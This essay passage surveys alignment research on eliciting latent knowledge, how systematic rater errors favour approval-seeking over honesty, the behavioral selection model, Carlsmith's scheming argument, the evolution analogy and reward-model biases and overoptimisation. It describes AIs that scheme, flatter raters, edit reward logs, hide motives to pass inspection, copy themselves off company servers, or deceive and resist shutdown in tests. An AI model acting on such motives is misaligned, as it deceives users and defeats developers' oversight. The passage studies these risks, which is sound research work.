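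*AGI Ruin* also claims that an AI which perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. It doesn't follow that training produces such an AI, and Yudkowsky argues elsewhere in the same list that training hard on an exact target does not make a system pursue that target. If raters' errors are systematic, the intended value can't be the best fit to the data, so a system will learn it only if the prior favours it or training fails to find the best fit.

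*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its best-known form. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what will happen and what the camera will show. People can judge only the video, which could mislead them if someone swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. Researchers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal state. They train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer.

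Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. When a theft is too clever for people to spot, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people make even one mistake in labelling the easy cases, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it copies the mistake. If they make none, the two fit equally well and only the prior can favour one over the other. An assistant faces the same choice whenever it could tell users either what is true or what they would accept as true.

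Christiano and colleagues were not confident that the prior would favour translation. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only rough counts and think in terms of objects, such as a shape that moves diagonally. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so the amount it stores grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and these grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator, and a training process that favours simplicity would produce the wrong reporter. If the predictor already contains a good model of people, as a language model does, the human simulator is simpler still because it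 can reuse that model.

Designing a better prior has proved difficult. Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *ELK prize results*, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. This would seem to count against the human simulator, whose answers depend only on what people can observe. But a reporter could earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of randomness to pick among the stories that fit the video.

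Christiano and colleagues treated mistakes in the data as the lesser problem. They reasoned that if the prior favours the direct translator, training will tolerate some mistakes, but the tolerable error rate falls as the amount of data needed grows. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will do. If training takes a billion examples, people might have to label a billion without a mistake. They suggested several ways to keep mistakes within this limit, such as penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, or having an AI critic point out how the person might be wrong. Researchers could also look for the few examples that most push the reporter towards simulating people, then relabel or remove them. This fits the arithmetic above, where three or four errors in 70 comparisons caused most of the damage. To find such examples,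 though, researchers would need some test cases on which they know the two reporters disagree.

### A window that may never open

Wentworth's hopeful scenario in *Alignment By Default* needs feedback that points to human values without revealing how people produced it. To see when this might happen in the toy example, suppose the learner must also rule out a million unrelated theories, each as likely at the start as the goodness theory and no better than a coin flip at predicting raters. With fully predictable errors in 5% of comparisons, the goodness theory gains about 0.71 bits per comparison on each of them and overtakes all of them combined after about 28 comparisons. The intended value then leads until about 70 comparisons, when the approval theory, which started 20 bits behind, catches up. With the half-predictable raters, the intended value leads from about 24 comparisons to 169. With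 purely random errors, it never loses its lead once it is ahead, so feedback with less predictable errors can be safer.

If the other theories fit the data more closely, the intended value may never lead. For example, if each of the million other theories matched the raters' choices 90% of the time, the goodness theory would need about 110 comparisons to overtake them, and the approval theory would already be ahead by then.

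Wentworth thought that most training objectives would fail in much this way, and that even a little data would be enough to distinguish the proxy from real human values. He placed some hope in trial and error, in which developers try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. But this repeats the problem when developers choose between systems, because they would be selecting for ones that appear to work. He considered this the most likely failure and called it deception, though not necessarily intentional. He also allowed for the chance that the network never forms a simple concept of human values, and put the whole path's chance of success at about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long run.

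### From predicting approval to wanting it

The argument so far is about predicting raters' choices, so it applies most directly to reward models. An assistant can know exactly how raters go wrong without acting on that knowledge. For the argument to apply to an assistant too, training has to base the assistant's goals on what it knows about raters.

Tyre and Wentworth disagreed about how reliably the proxy would win. Wentworth expected an AI to develop reasonable concepts of both human happiness and the process that produces its ratings. When making people happy and getting high ratings require different actions in training, pursuing ratings earns more reward, so he expected the AI to end up planning for high ratings. Tyre objected that an AI has no clear picture of the rating process early in training. It would first learn simpler lessons, such as not hurting people, and these might survive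 once it understands how raters work.

Tyre also noticed that this hope requires the AI to generalise by the right amount. It has to learn to respect people's bodies in general from penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing them. If it generalises too little, it might avoid stabbing people with pine-handled knives and see birch-handled ones as a loophole. But it must not generalise so far that it only learns to "do whatever the rating process rewards". Wentworth replied that general intelligence mostly consists of planning with concepts, so trained-in urges should matter less in an advanced AI than they do in humans. Tyre was not convinced, since GPT-4 was already fairly general and looked more like a collection of overlapping habits.

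Gradient descent also differs from Bayes' rule in ways that could change the outcome. The order of the evidence makes no difference to a Bayesian learner, but it can matter in real training. An AI that loses reward for a trick a few times early on may never try it again, and so never discover a subtler version that would have earned reward. A Bayesian learner also assumes that only one of its theories is right, whereas a network can combine them. It could care about the user's good and separately favor confident phrasing. Such a mixture might fit the raters' judgments as well as the approval theory does, yet behave much more like the intended goal in unfamiliar situations.

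Training can also fit raters' errors by giving the AI a false belief and leaving its goal unchanged. Suppose an AI wants to do what its developers want, but loses reward because it won't write a mistaken test's expected answer into its program. Training could make it want to write in such answers, or make it believe that the developers want it to. An AI with the false belief would stop once the developers convinced it that they don't want this.

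*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a learner in a similar position. The learner can consider only a limited set of theories about its feedback, all of them false. For example, it may be unable to distinguish agreeing with the user from being correct. It adopts whichever theory best fits the feedback on its own past actions, then takes the action that looks best under that theory. Agreeing with users brings approval, which the learner takes as a sign that it was right, so it keeps agreeing. Depending on the rewards, its behaviour either settles into sycophancy or keeps alternating between sycophancy and honesty.

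The starting assumption looks too strong for current chatbots, which can explain the difference between agreeing with someone and being right. The feedback loop is more realistic, because in reinforcement learning the assistant's own answers determine what the grader sees, whereas the comparisons in the Bayesian example are fixed. An assistant that has begun to flatter therefore gives the grader fewer frank answers to reward.

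### Which motives does reinforcement learning strengthen?

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a way to reason about goals that doesn't treat the AI as a predictor of ratings. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asks which motives lead to behaviour that causes training to strengthen those same motives. It answers with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. For the hypothetical coding agent described earlier, the main chain is:

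$$\text{actions}\rightarrow\text{tests passed, reward model's score}\rightarrow\text{reward}\rightarrow\text{influence in deployment}\rightarrow\text{long-term outcomes}$$

A motive has influence in deployment if it still shapes what the AI does once people are using it. In this simplified graph, only reward leads to this influence. We can judge how well a motive would fare by finding its aim on the graph and estimating how much reward the AI would collect while pursuing it.

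Training can strengthen a motive even if achieving its aim doesn't cause reward. An agent might want the reward figure stored in its log files to be as high as possible. If it can raise that figure only by passing tests, it will pass tests, and training will strengthen the motive. If it learns to edit the log files, the figure rises but the reward that training uses does not, so the editing doesn't strengthen the motive. How much training strengthens this motive therefore depends on what the agent can do.

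Mallen and Shlegeris identify three families of motives that earn the maximum reward in this graph. *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment or a close cause of it, such as reward. Developers can distinguish an AI that wants reward from one that wants influence with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to train this tendency out of it. The influence-seeker behaves well to hide its motive.

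*Schemers* have goals that gaining influence would help them achieve. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future has a reason to score well in training now, so that developers deploy it and it can gain power. The same is true of an AI with almost any other long-term goal. But a schemer will sometimes give up reward for a better way to reach its goal, such as copying itself out of the company's computers. If it acts at the wrong time, developers may catch it or training may remove the motive.

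*Optimal kludges* are bundles of narrower motives that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour. One motive might be to pass tests, including mistaken ones, another to satisfy the reward model, and others might operate only in certain settings. None of them has to concern reward itself. If a new training environment suits none of these motives, but the AI knows what would earn reward there, the kludge does badly and training strengthens more general motives. Language models learn general patterns for a similar reason, since these help with more text than a memorised passage does. But developers may use only a few grading methods, and one motive for each could then be enough.

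When some of the tests are mistaken, the intended goal doesn't belong to any of these families, which counts against it but doesn't rule it out. By loose analogy with Bayesian updating, a prediction should be drawn from the final distribution over motives, which still depends on the prior, rather than simply being the motive that scores highest.

The prior still matters partly because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the AI tries. Suppose an agent would try an exploit once in a million attempts, and training includes 100,000 attempts on tasks where it would work. There is about a 90% chance that the agent never tries it, in which case the extra reward has no effect on its weights. A reward model lacks this protection because it learns from every rater error in its data, whoever wrote the answers. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models probably finish training without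 trying some of the reward-earning tricks that training would have favoured, which leaves their behaviour closer to that of the pretrained model.

Training also stops before behaviour is perfect, so an AI that pursues the intended goal and earns nearly all the available reward may face too little pressure to change. The AI could also develop a few minor unintended motives that lead it to earn the remaining reward, while the intended goal still governs most of what it does. Developers can further improve the intended goal's odds by making the behaviour they want very prominent in what the model learns. These protections will probably weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, which gives the AI more chances to find exploits and more pressure to use them. A more capable AI may also work out exploits by reasoning rather than finding them by chance.

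Other parts of the prior favour different motives. A single general aim such as reward may take up less of the network than dozens of special-purpose motives, so a preference for simplicity could favour fitness-seekers and schemers. A preference for speed could favour habits, which require no reasoning about how to earn reward. A schemer that only seeks reward during training might also lose its unused long-term aim and become a reward-seeker. More training eventually outweighs some of these influences, such as imitation of human text, but it may never outweigh this tendency to lose unused aims. In an exact Bayesian calculation, by contrast, enough evidence would overwhelm any finite initial advantage.

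Developers also choose between finished models, so selection doesn't depend only on reward. They can reject a model that fails an honest test or behaves badly in an evaluation it never trained on. This should favor the intended goal, but it also favors any AI that behaves well only because it wants developers to release it. Mallen and Shlegeris consider such AIs less likely than strict reward-seekers to fail inspection.

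They acknowledge that their model won't be very useful if the final motives depend heavily on the order in which earlier ones formed. In that case, which motives training can reach from the AI's current state would matter more than which ones score best overall.

### The nearest goal that earns full reward

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considered an AI somewhat above human level that has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and is trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He gave about a 25% chance that gaining power later would be a substantial part of its reason for performing well. One argument behind his concern appears in a section also published separately as *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the form of gradient descent that developers normally use.

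The argument begins when an AI comes to understand that it is in training. Its goal probably earns less than the maximum reward. The AI now knows enough to pursue reward if it had a motive, and giving it one may be the easiest way for gradient descent to raise its score. Gradient descent therefore moves it to the *nearest max-reward goal*, the one that requires the least change. Carlsmith's worry is that this will be a schemer's goal, because so many goals would lead an AI to scheme. An AI that wants gold coins by the end of the current task would only need to lose the time limit to want gold coins for all time, which could give it a reason to seek power. He compares this to an area with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the closest restaurant is probably Chinese if you have no other information.

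Carlsmith had several doubts about his own argument, though he still found it fairly worrying. Gradient descent takes tiny steps, each of which has to increase the reward, and it isn't clear that an AI with a slightly weaker time limit on its goals would earn any more than before. Earlier training has also already pushed the AI close to other goals. An AI with a slightly skewed idea of honesty might need only to correct it, and one that cares about something like human approval might need only a small change to care about the verdicts of raters or a reward model. If the AI's goals are a tangle of habits focused on the current task, redirecting all of them towards the distant future should take more work than adjusting them where they are.

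In the honesty example, which bears most directly on the choice between the intended value and a proxy, Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that the feedback is accurate. Real honesty then earns full reward, so gradient descent doesn't move the AI any further. If raters sometimes prefer a comforting falsehood, honesty earns slightly less than full reward, and approval is the nearby goal that earns the rest. The need for small steps may protect against scheming, but it gives much less protection here, because an AI can move from honesty towards approval one white lie at a time, earning a little more reward for each lie the raters like.

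## What does human evolution show about landing near a target and missing it?

Natural selection and AI training both keep whatever scores well. Selection has produced at least one species that can reason about its own goals, so we can compare what people want with what selection favored, and the two don't match. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a warning that an AI's goals won't match its training target either. Their critics think the comparison misdescribes evolution, AI training or both.

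### What natural selection rewards

*Inclusive genetic fitness* is an organism's success at spreading its genes, both through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' reproduction. Relatives count because they carry many of the same genes. In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping a relative will spread:

$$r\,b > c$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up and $b$ is the number of extra offspring the relative has. Relatedness, $r$, is roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same copy of the gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

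Suppose a woman spends years helping her sister, has one child fewer as a result, and enables her sister to raise three more. Then $rb$ is 1.5, which is more than the one child she forgoes, so selection favours the help. For a cousin, $rb$ would be 0.375 and selection would work against it. In the same units, a woman who has two children and adds three to her sister's family scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, compared with 3 for a woman who has three children and helps nobody.

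In the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby set out the principle that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce, such as hunger or affection for family. People babysit a niece, for example, without first calculating the effect on their fitness. Biologists had often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise fitness, which was useful for predicting how they forage or choose mates. On Cosmides and Tooby's view, the brain contains many separate mechanisms that respond to food, mates, children and kin. These things were usually associated with fitness, so they are proxies in the sense used here.

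### From sugar to sucralose

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has four steps:

- Natural selection favoured genes that increased inclusive genetic fitness.
- It gave people drives that usually increased fitness at the time, such as a taste for sugar, and no desire for fitness itself.
- Technology later gave people ways to satisfy those drives without increasing their fitness.
- AI training resembles selection in the ways that matter, so an AI's drives will fit its training target only until the AI has new options.

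AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's main example. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, and humans evolved to seek it by enjoying sweetness. People now make sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares makes the same point with Oreos and Doritos. He says a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them became a big one after "a technological upgrade".

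For AI, the counterpart of sweetness is whatever training rewards directly. Developers can't install a wish to help people, so they reward outward signs of help, such as people's expressed approval. A more powerful AI might discover that drugging people produces more approval than helping them does. Or its training might leave it with a stranger preference, which it could best satisfy with something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. Only the first goal, approval, is close to human concepts. We can't tell from the food example which kind of goal to expect.

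The sucralose example also has a flaw, which *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out. Selection rewarded reproduction, and calories mattered only as a means to it. Where food is plentiful, a taste for sugar makes people obese, which harms their health and fertility. Sucralose reduces this harm, so it brings people's behaviour closer to what selection rewarded. The objection seems right, but the argument still holds with sugar as the example, because the taste that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to eat more than is good for them.

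### Contraception and the fall in births

Birth rates are a more direct test because they measure a large part of fitness. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that human behaviour diverged from reproductive fitness when people acquired a lot of new technology, including contraception, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, rather than earlier, when farming began.

The world's fertility rate has fallen from almost 5 children per woman in 1950 to 2.2 now, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* The rate is 1.5 to 1.6 in the United States, Britain and France, about 1 in China and 0.8 in South Korea. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, or slightly more where many children die. In an August 2026 paper, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the worldwide replacement rate nearer 2.2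 and conclude that humanity has probably fallen below it for the first time. Under the UN's central projection, this won't happen for another two decades, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

A small family isn't proof of low fitness, though. Parents with fewer children can invest more in each, and those children may have more children of their own. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* tested for such a trade-off using church records of three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern health care. The researchers could count each woman's grandchildren as well as her children, and they found evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and how well those children did, so counting births alone can be a misleading way to measure fitness.

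This doesn't show that today's small families leave more descendants in the long run. For that, an only child would have to leave more than three times as many descendants as each of three siblings would have left. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* notes that many evolutionary demographers have defended the idea that modern low fertility is adaptive, and *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 review, describes research on both sides. The idea is hard to defend for whole countries because fertility has fallen so far. At South Korea's current rate, each generation is about 38% the size of the one before, so after three generations there would be five or six people for every hundred in the first. Greater investment in each child could raise incomes throughout that period without producing enough grandchildren to offset the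 decline.

Contraception is probably not the main cause of the fall in births. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, Europe's first great fall, from more than five children per mother to fewer than three, took place between the late nineteenth century and about 1970. The contraceptive pill arrived only around 1960. The fall is also puzzling because living standards were rising, and animals usually reproduce more when they have more resources. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several evolutionary explanations, including two in which low fertility is not adaptive. One, called "adaptive lag", holds that selection never shaped people to choose the best family size, and that modern contraception has separated sex from reproduction. The other holds that parents in wage economies put almost unlimited effort into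 their children's skills.

Kaj Sotala also rejects the simple story about contraception, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. People limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have had smaller families than farmers, who benefit from having more children. Sotala concludes that people evolved a way of weighing children against other things, and that this mechanism still works as it always did. A desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, so people also evolved desires to have children and care for them.

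This account is more convincing than one in which people wanted only sex and then discovered condoms. But it still supports the point Yudkowsky and Soares most need. If the way of weighing costs and benefits that once gave foragers enough surviving children now gives South Korean women an average of 0.8, then the motives have stayed the same while their effect on fitness has changed.

### Was fitness ever the target?

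Sotala mainly objects that natural selection never had fitness as its target. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for paleness. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for pale colour, 48 carry one copy and 16 carry none. The breeder mates all the moths with two copies, three quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. The pale variant's share of the gene pool rises from 60% to 67.5%. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, each pale copy in the old generation leaves 45 copies on average, and each dark copy leaves 32.5.

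Those two averages are the variants' fitnesses. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the fitnesses measure only how strongly, so the calculation would be the same if birds did the selecting. In England, birds at first favoured pale peppered moths by eating the dark ones, which stood out more. Birds favoured dark moths when soot blackened the cities and pale ones again when the air cleared, so "selection for fitness" described opposite changes at different times.

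Selection can even reverse itself without any change from outside. Bacteria that make both a poison and its antidote kill their rivals. Once only immune bacteria remain, making the poison wastes energy, so selection removes first the poison and then the antidote. The population is then vulnerable, and bacteria that make both can spread again. A developer training a network to classify pictures doesn't keep reversing the criterion like this. Sotala therefore expects AIs to be more likely than evolved creatures to do what their training selected for.

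He is probably right that "evolution optimised us for fitness" is loose shorthand, but the argument depends only on selection having favoured drives for their effects, those effects having changed, and creatures having kept the drives anyway. Many human motives are general enough to produce entirely new behaviour. People have always feared disease and grieved for their families, but only recently could they respond by eradicating smallpox. An ancestor could have understood that motive and probably would have approved, so new behaviour doesn't by itself mean that a motive has gone wrong.

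Sotala's hopeful conclusion about AI depends on what the constant criterion is. If that criterion is a score based on raters' choices, an AI that reliably did what its training selected for would copy the raters' weakness for flattery.

### Is a population of eight billion a success?

Jacob Cannell draws the opposite lesson from the human case in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a feared moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead of its good behaviour. Cannell measures evolutionary success by the number of copies of a species' genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He argues that if intelligence regularly broke the link between drives and reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of species that became too intelligent to reproduce, but we know of none. He admits that this argument is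 complicated by the fact that we could only be asking the question on a planet where things had gone fairly well.

Readers objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes with the most copies in total. One reader illustrated this with two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. In a habitat with a fixed capacity, gene A spreads to every member of the species and gene B disappears, even if this drives the species to extinction.

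*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* applies similar reasoning to foxes that might hold back from breeding to prevent famine. Foxes that hold back have fewer offspring, while all their neighbours benefit. Restraint can spread only if the benefits are large enough, and go to relatives often enough, to make up for the lost offspring, which the essay presents as unlikely. If selection doesn't favour population size, a large population is weak evidence that its members' motives match what selection does favour.

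Cannell replied that competition between larger groups also matters, and that humans have not failed by any reasonable measure. That may be true of the species, but it doesn't explain what individual people want. A man who cared only about fitness would pay to donate sperm as often as any clinic would let him. Soares grants that people care about their children, often deeply, but argues that this is different from caring about their own genes. Few parents would love a child less on learning that a fertility clinic had mixed up the embryos. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes the passage Cannell was answering, in which Soares observes that people did not start eating for the sake of fitness once they could reason about it. They invented condoms, and would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

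Cannell's example also depends on averaging over many people. Humanity can grow while millions of people choose to have no children, because others have several. The same protection would work for AI only if many systems had differing goals and none had too much power. Running a million copies of one model wouldn't provide it, because every copy would have the same flaws.

### The concept our ancestors lacked

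In an essay on the book's argument, Carlsmith identifies what is probably the most important difference between evolution and AI training. Selection could not have given early humans a desire for inclusive genetic fitness, because people developed that concept only recently. A language model, by contrast, learns what "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" mean during pretraining, before developers start rewarding it for being helpful and honest. Carlsmith argues that learning these concepts so early makes them more likely to shape the model's motives.

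Yudkowsky had made a closely related point about humans years earlier in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he asks why selection gave people any motive other than fitness. A species with only that motive would eat because it had concluded that it needed food to reproduce. Its older women would look after their grandchildren until illness made them a net burden, and would then kill themselves. He answers that no brain contained the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, so selection could only reward separate drives for sweetness, sex, status and so on.

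This weakens the analogy considerably. Human evolution shows what happens when a process rewards something its creatures cannot think about, so it offers little guidance on what happens when they can. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that an AI's goals will fall outside human concepts altogether, and the behaviour of current models is some evidence against that claim. Carlsmith notes that fairly simple training on human feedback has produced assistants whose good behaviour carries over reasonably well to unfamiliar requests. When models deceive people or resist shutdown in tests, they mostly seem to be trying to finish a task, remain helpful or harmless, play some recognisable character, or keep power for its own sake. He adds that anyone who counts a model's bad behaviour as evidence about alignment should also count its good behaviour.

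Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the question. A model can understand honesty without wanting to be honest. He also finds it quite plausible that current models' motives would look strange to us if we understood them properly, and that the models will behave more strangely as they encounter new situations.

Early humans could not have aimed at fitness or at "whatever selection rewards", because they had neither concept. A language model has concepts of both honesty and approval, so it can aim at either honesty or whatever its grader rewards. This difference therefore does little to favour the intended goal over a nearby proxy. In this respect models are in a riskier position than our ancestors were, since they can understand the process that scores them well enough to exploit its mistakes.

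In a few cases, early humans already had a suitable concept. They certainly had the concept of a child, and wanting children is about as close to fitness as any motive they could have had. Many people do want children, often intensely, but that desire competes with others, and people also want to protect other people's children. Early humans also understood both helping a friend and being seen to help, and most people seem to care about both. If AI training works similarly, it might produce a mixture of the intended goal and closely related goals.

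### Genes, brains and lifetime learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that AI training is more like learning within a single lifetime than like evolution. The animals in one generation collectively go through many billions of learning steps. When they die, what they learned is lost, and the only lasting change is a slight shift in which traits are common. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that does the learning and keeps each adjustment. Pope was writing about sudden jumps in ability, but the distinction also matters for values. On this view, evolution resembles a developer designing a learning system, and growing up resembles the training itself.

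Pope and the researcher Alex Turner have developed an account of human values along these lines. Genes cannot easily specify a love of one's grandmother or of justice, because each brain forms those concepts from its own experience. They can build simple reward circuits that respond to things like sweetness, warmth and pain. As a child learns, values form around the people and activities that are present when the circuits respond. On this account, genes also have no direct way to attach a desire to a useful concept once a brain has learned it. Gradient descent, by contrast, can strengthen whatever part of a network helped to raise the score, including a concept that the network has only just learned.

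In this comparison, an AI's reward corresponds to activity in a person's reward circuits. Most parents would refuse a drug that made them blissfully happy but indifferent to their children, even though their love for their children grew partly out of rewarding experiences. They value their children rather than the reward. But people can also become addicted and pursue something close to the reward itself, sacrificing everything else they value. The example of parents makes it plausible that an AI could value what its training rewarded without valuing the reward, but addiction shows that this isn't guaranteed.

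Lifetime learning also provides billions of examples, while the evolution of human intelligence provides only one. Some of these examples closely resemble the choice between honesty and approval. Parents who praise honesty and punish lying raise many honest children, but also some who become careful not to get caught. When parents miss some lies, a child who lies selectively does better than an honest one, just as an assistant that lies selectively does better when raters can't check its answers.

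The comparison has weaknesses of its own. People pass much of what they learn on to their children through teaching and imitation, so a generation's learning isn't entirely lost. Human reward circuits also evolved alongside the brains they train, so if they reliably produce kindness, that may depend on details nobody has copied into AI training. Unlike a chatbot, a child has a body, depends on other people for years, and lives among others of roughly equal power.

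### What one case can show

Different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. On the savannah, a creature that wanted as many descendants as possible would have behaved much like one that wanted as many copies of its DNA as possible, or one that wanted sex with fertile partners, so selection could barely favour one over the others. The principle would hold even if humans had never existed, so someone who already accepts it may learn little more from evolution. The human case is most useful as evidence against the belief that a strong enough training process must produce a mind that wants what the process rewards.

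A better match between human desires and fitness might not have been reassuring. The counterpart of fitness in AI training is the score, which is only a proxy for what developers want. If people had turned out to want fitness above everything else, the natural prediction would be that AIs will want reward above everything else, including the reward for fooling a grader. People actually keep drives that merely used to raise fitness, which suggests an AI could keep a habit of honesty after discovering that flattery scores higher. An AI that doesn't learn to want the score might therefore end up either closer to what developers want or further from it.

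Some human drives have carried over to modern conditions fairly well. Ancestors who killed at random risked being killed or driven out, and most people today have a strong aversion to killing. The aversion differs between people, gives way under enough pressure, and seems weaker for methods unlike anything our ancestors had, such as drone strikes. But it has survived an enormous change in circumstances, so if sweeteners count as a failure, it should count as at least a partial success.

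Simple arithmetic shows how little a single case reveals about how often such misses happen. Suppose someone begins with no idea how often processes like this one miss, and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After one observed miss, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{miss rate} < x) = x^2$$

The average estimate rises from 50% to 67%, but the range covering 90% of the probability still runs from about 22% to 97%. Even this update gives the analogy too much weight, because it assumes that evolution and AI training are two draws from the same collection of processes, which Carlsmith and Pope give good reasons to doubt. It also assumes that nobody chose the example because it was a miss.

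AI developers can also do things that natural selection couldn't. They can test a model in thousands of invented situations, correct it partway through training, look for warning signs inside the network, and start again if they dislike the result. Selection couldn't test human appetites against supermarkets before supermarkets existed. However, human drives diverged most sharply from fitness after people gained new powers, and developers will struggle to test convincingly how a model would behave with powers it doesn't yet have. They can study misses that appear without such a leap in power directly, rather than by analogy, by repeating a training run with a known target and measuring how far the result falls from it.

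## What goes wrong when a reward model stands in for human judgement?

Researchers can study reward models directly by training one on choices made according to a known standard and measuring how far its scores depart from that standard. A reward model's score can misrepresent the quality of an answer because the model mispredicts what raters would choose or because the raters choose the worse answer. More data and larger models make the predictions more accurate, but they don't correct the raters' mistakes.

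### From choices to a score

The formula given earlier, which turns a difference in scores into a predicted choice, is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Fitting a reward model amounts to running the formula backwards. If a share $P$ of raters choose answer A over answer B, the scores that fit their choices best satisfy

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose 80% of raters choose the friendlier of two correct answers. Friendliness is then worth $\ln 4$, or 1.39 points. Suppose also that when a correct answer is paired with an equally friendly wrong one, only 60% choose the correct one, because many raters miss the mistake. Correctness is then worth $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41 points. If the two effects add, a friendly wrong answer outscores a curt correct one by 0.98 points, and the reward model predicts that 73% of raters will choose it.

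Even when a reward model is fitted correctly, its score measures how reliably raters notice and like a feature of an answer, which can be very different from how much that feature matters to the user. A mistake that would cost someone their savings lowers the score only slightly if it is hard to spot.

### Length, confidence and agreement

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for errors of this kind in five public reward models, including the one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. To test for length bias, they had the models score correct and wrong answers to school maths problems, first with correct answers averaging 171 words and then with the same answers padded to an average of 477. Padding doesn't make an answer less correct, but it changed how often the correct answer scored higher for all five models. The oldest model did no better than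 chance at ordinary lengths and usually favoured the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Confident wording had a more uniform effect. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Training on such scores rewards an assistant for sounding certain, even when doubt is justified.

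To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, the researchers kept only the questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. With the suggestion added, the reward models favoured the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of those questions, depending on the model.

Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases by finding a direction in the reward model's activations that tracked the unwanted feature and removing it, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. The same method failed for agreement, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Users are often right, so a good answer often agrees with them, and the reward model doesn't cleanly separate agreeing with a correct user from agreeing with a mistaken one.

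Biases can also be linked. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that an assistant trained to exploit a reward model's weakness for either length or flattery also became more prone to the other. Correcting one bias may therefore shift training towards another.

### Pushing on an imperfect score

A reward model that ranks most pairs of answers correctly is useful, and training against it improves answers at first. Overoptimisation begins when developers push the score so far that true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

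Collecting enough human choices would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion weights, and its scores defined true quality in the experiment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised an assistant's answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

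They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the assistant writes $n$ answers to a request and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier the chosen answers have become. For best-of-n it equals $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, and the starting model's average gold score is set at zero, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

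$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain from optimisation and $\beta$ how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

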